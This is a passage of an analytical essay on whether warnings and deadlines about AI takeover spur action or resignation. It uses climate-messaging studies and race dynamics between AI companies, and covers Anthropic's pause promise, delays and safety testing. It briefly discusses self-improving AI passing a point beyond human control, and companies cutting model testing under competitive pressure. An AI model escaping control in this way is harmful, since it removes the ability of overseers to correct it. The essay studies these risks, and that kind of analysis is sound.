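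A gloomy message about the consequences of climate change raised willingness to share by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other message. But people who read it did less of the tree-planting task, and no message increased that work. Support for policy rose most, by 2.6 points, among people who wrote a letter to someone in a future generation. People may have done less of the task partly because they were tired after spending time on the message, but tiredness would not explain why the gloomy message raised willingness to share so much.

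If people react to AI in the same way, warnings of takeover will spread widely but produce little of the work that changes policy, such as organising, bargaining or attending hearings. How widely a warning is shared online would then be a poor guide to its effect. The comparison is limited because searching for numbers to get trees planted has little in common with striking over a contract, and nobody has run the same test with warnings about AI.

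Setting a deadline adds another problem. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2019), Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues criticised the slogan that the world had twelve years left, which campaigners had drawn from a 2018 United Nations report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. Climate damage grows with each fraction of a degree, with no sudden jump in 2030. Asayama and colleagues feared that people would become cynical or give up once the date passed, and that before then politicians could use the emergency to justify drastic measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth.

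This criticism applies only partly to AI. Self-improving AI might have a threshold after which people could no longer take back control, whereas warming has no such threshold in a particular year. But nobody knows the date, and a forecaster who keeps moving it will lose listeners even if the danger is real. The AI Futures Project partly addresses this problem by publishing its forecasting errors. In February it reported that events were moving more slowly than in its scenario, which makes its November warning somewhat harder to dismiss.

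### When a near deadline speeds people up

Believing that the contest will soon be decided seems to make people hurry if they also believe that nobody can bind their rivals. Suppose two companies have agreed to go slowly. A company that breaks the agreement gains as much as it would from six months of mutual restraint, but the other company then abandons restraint too. Cheating therefore benefits a company if less than six months remain before one of them wins for good, but not if three years remain. A forecast that cuts the expected time from three years to five months can wreck a voluntary agreement even though neither company has become greedier.

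For the same reason, a warning is most likely to produce restraint when it comes with an enforceable rule and enough time to adopt it. The employees' letter asked for tools before anybody needed them. Amodei named a number of days and an agency. A warning to people who control, for example, a training schedule can also have an effect before any law exists, as Anthropic's six weeks show.

People who hear the forecast date but have no part in the decision are the most likely to resign themselves to the outcome. If the forecast is for 2027 and a law might take until 2028, a voter has good reason to think voting is pointless. The psychological studies of speed limits and phone bans suggest that any visible doubt about the outcome can turn acceptance into defiance. Lifland and colleagues kept that doubt visible by making their forecast conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but headlines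 can easily drop the condition.

### Belief and effect at the companies

The heads of the AI companies probably believe that AI will soon do most AI research. Anthropic stated this expectation in a securities filing, where a false statement can lead to lawsuits, and it had played down the speed-up in August, when exaggerating would have been easier. The claim that competitors were going full speed was also largely true, so any effect it had would not be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's strict sense, which requires the claim to be false at first.

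These beliefs seem to have influenced some decisions more than others. Without fast competitors, Anthropic would have had little reason to drop its promise to pause, although it might have done so anyway once keeping the promise became expensive. Fear of self-improving AI very likely caused the company's delay in November, since it gave no commercial reason for it. Companies would have reason to delegate research to AI even without these beliefs, because AI that doubles the speed of the work is worth using whatever rivals do.

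Rivals affect how carefully the companies delegate to AI more than whether they delegate. A company could use AI for research and still spend a month testing each new model before trusting it to help build the next one. Fear of falling behind shortens that testing, and the waiting period would protect the time for it. METR's evidence concerns speed, so it cannot show how much checking Anthropic's researchers have given up.

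The February decision may have made the claim of a race truer for other companies, because their employees could no longer point to Anthropic's promise to pause as a reason for making one. Amodei describes the opposite influence, a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy a safety practice because recruits and customers ask for it. He can cite outside evaluators, which Anthropic adopted first and the White House later recommended to the whole industry, but no competitor has yet copied the 14-day wait.
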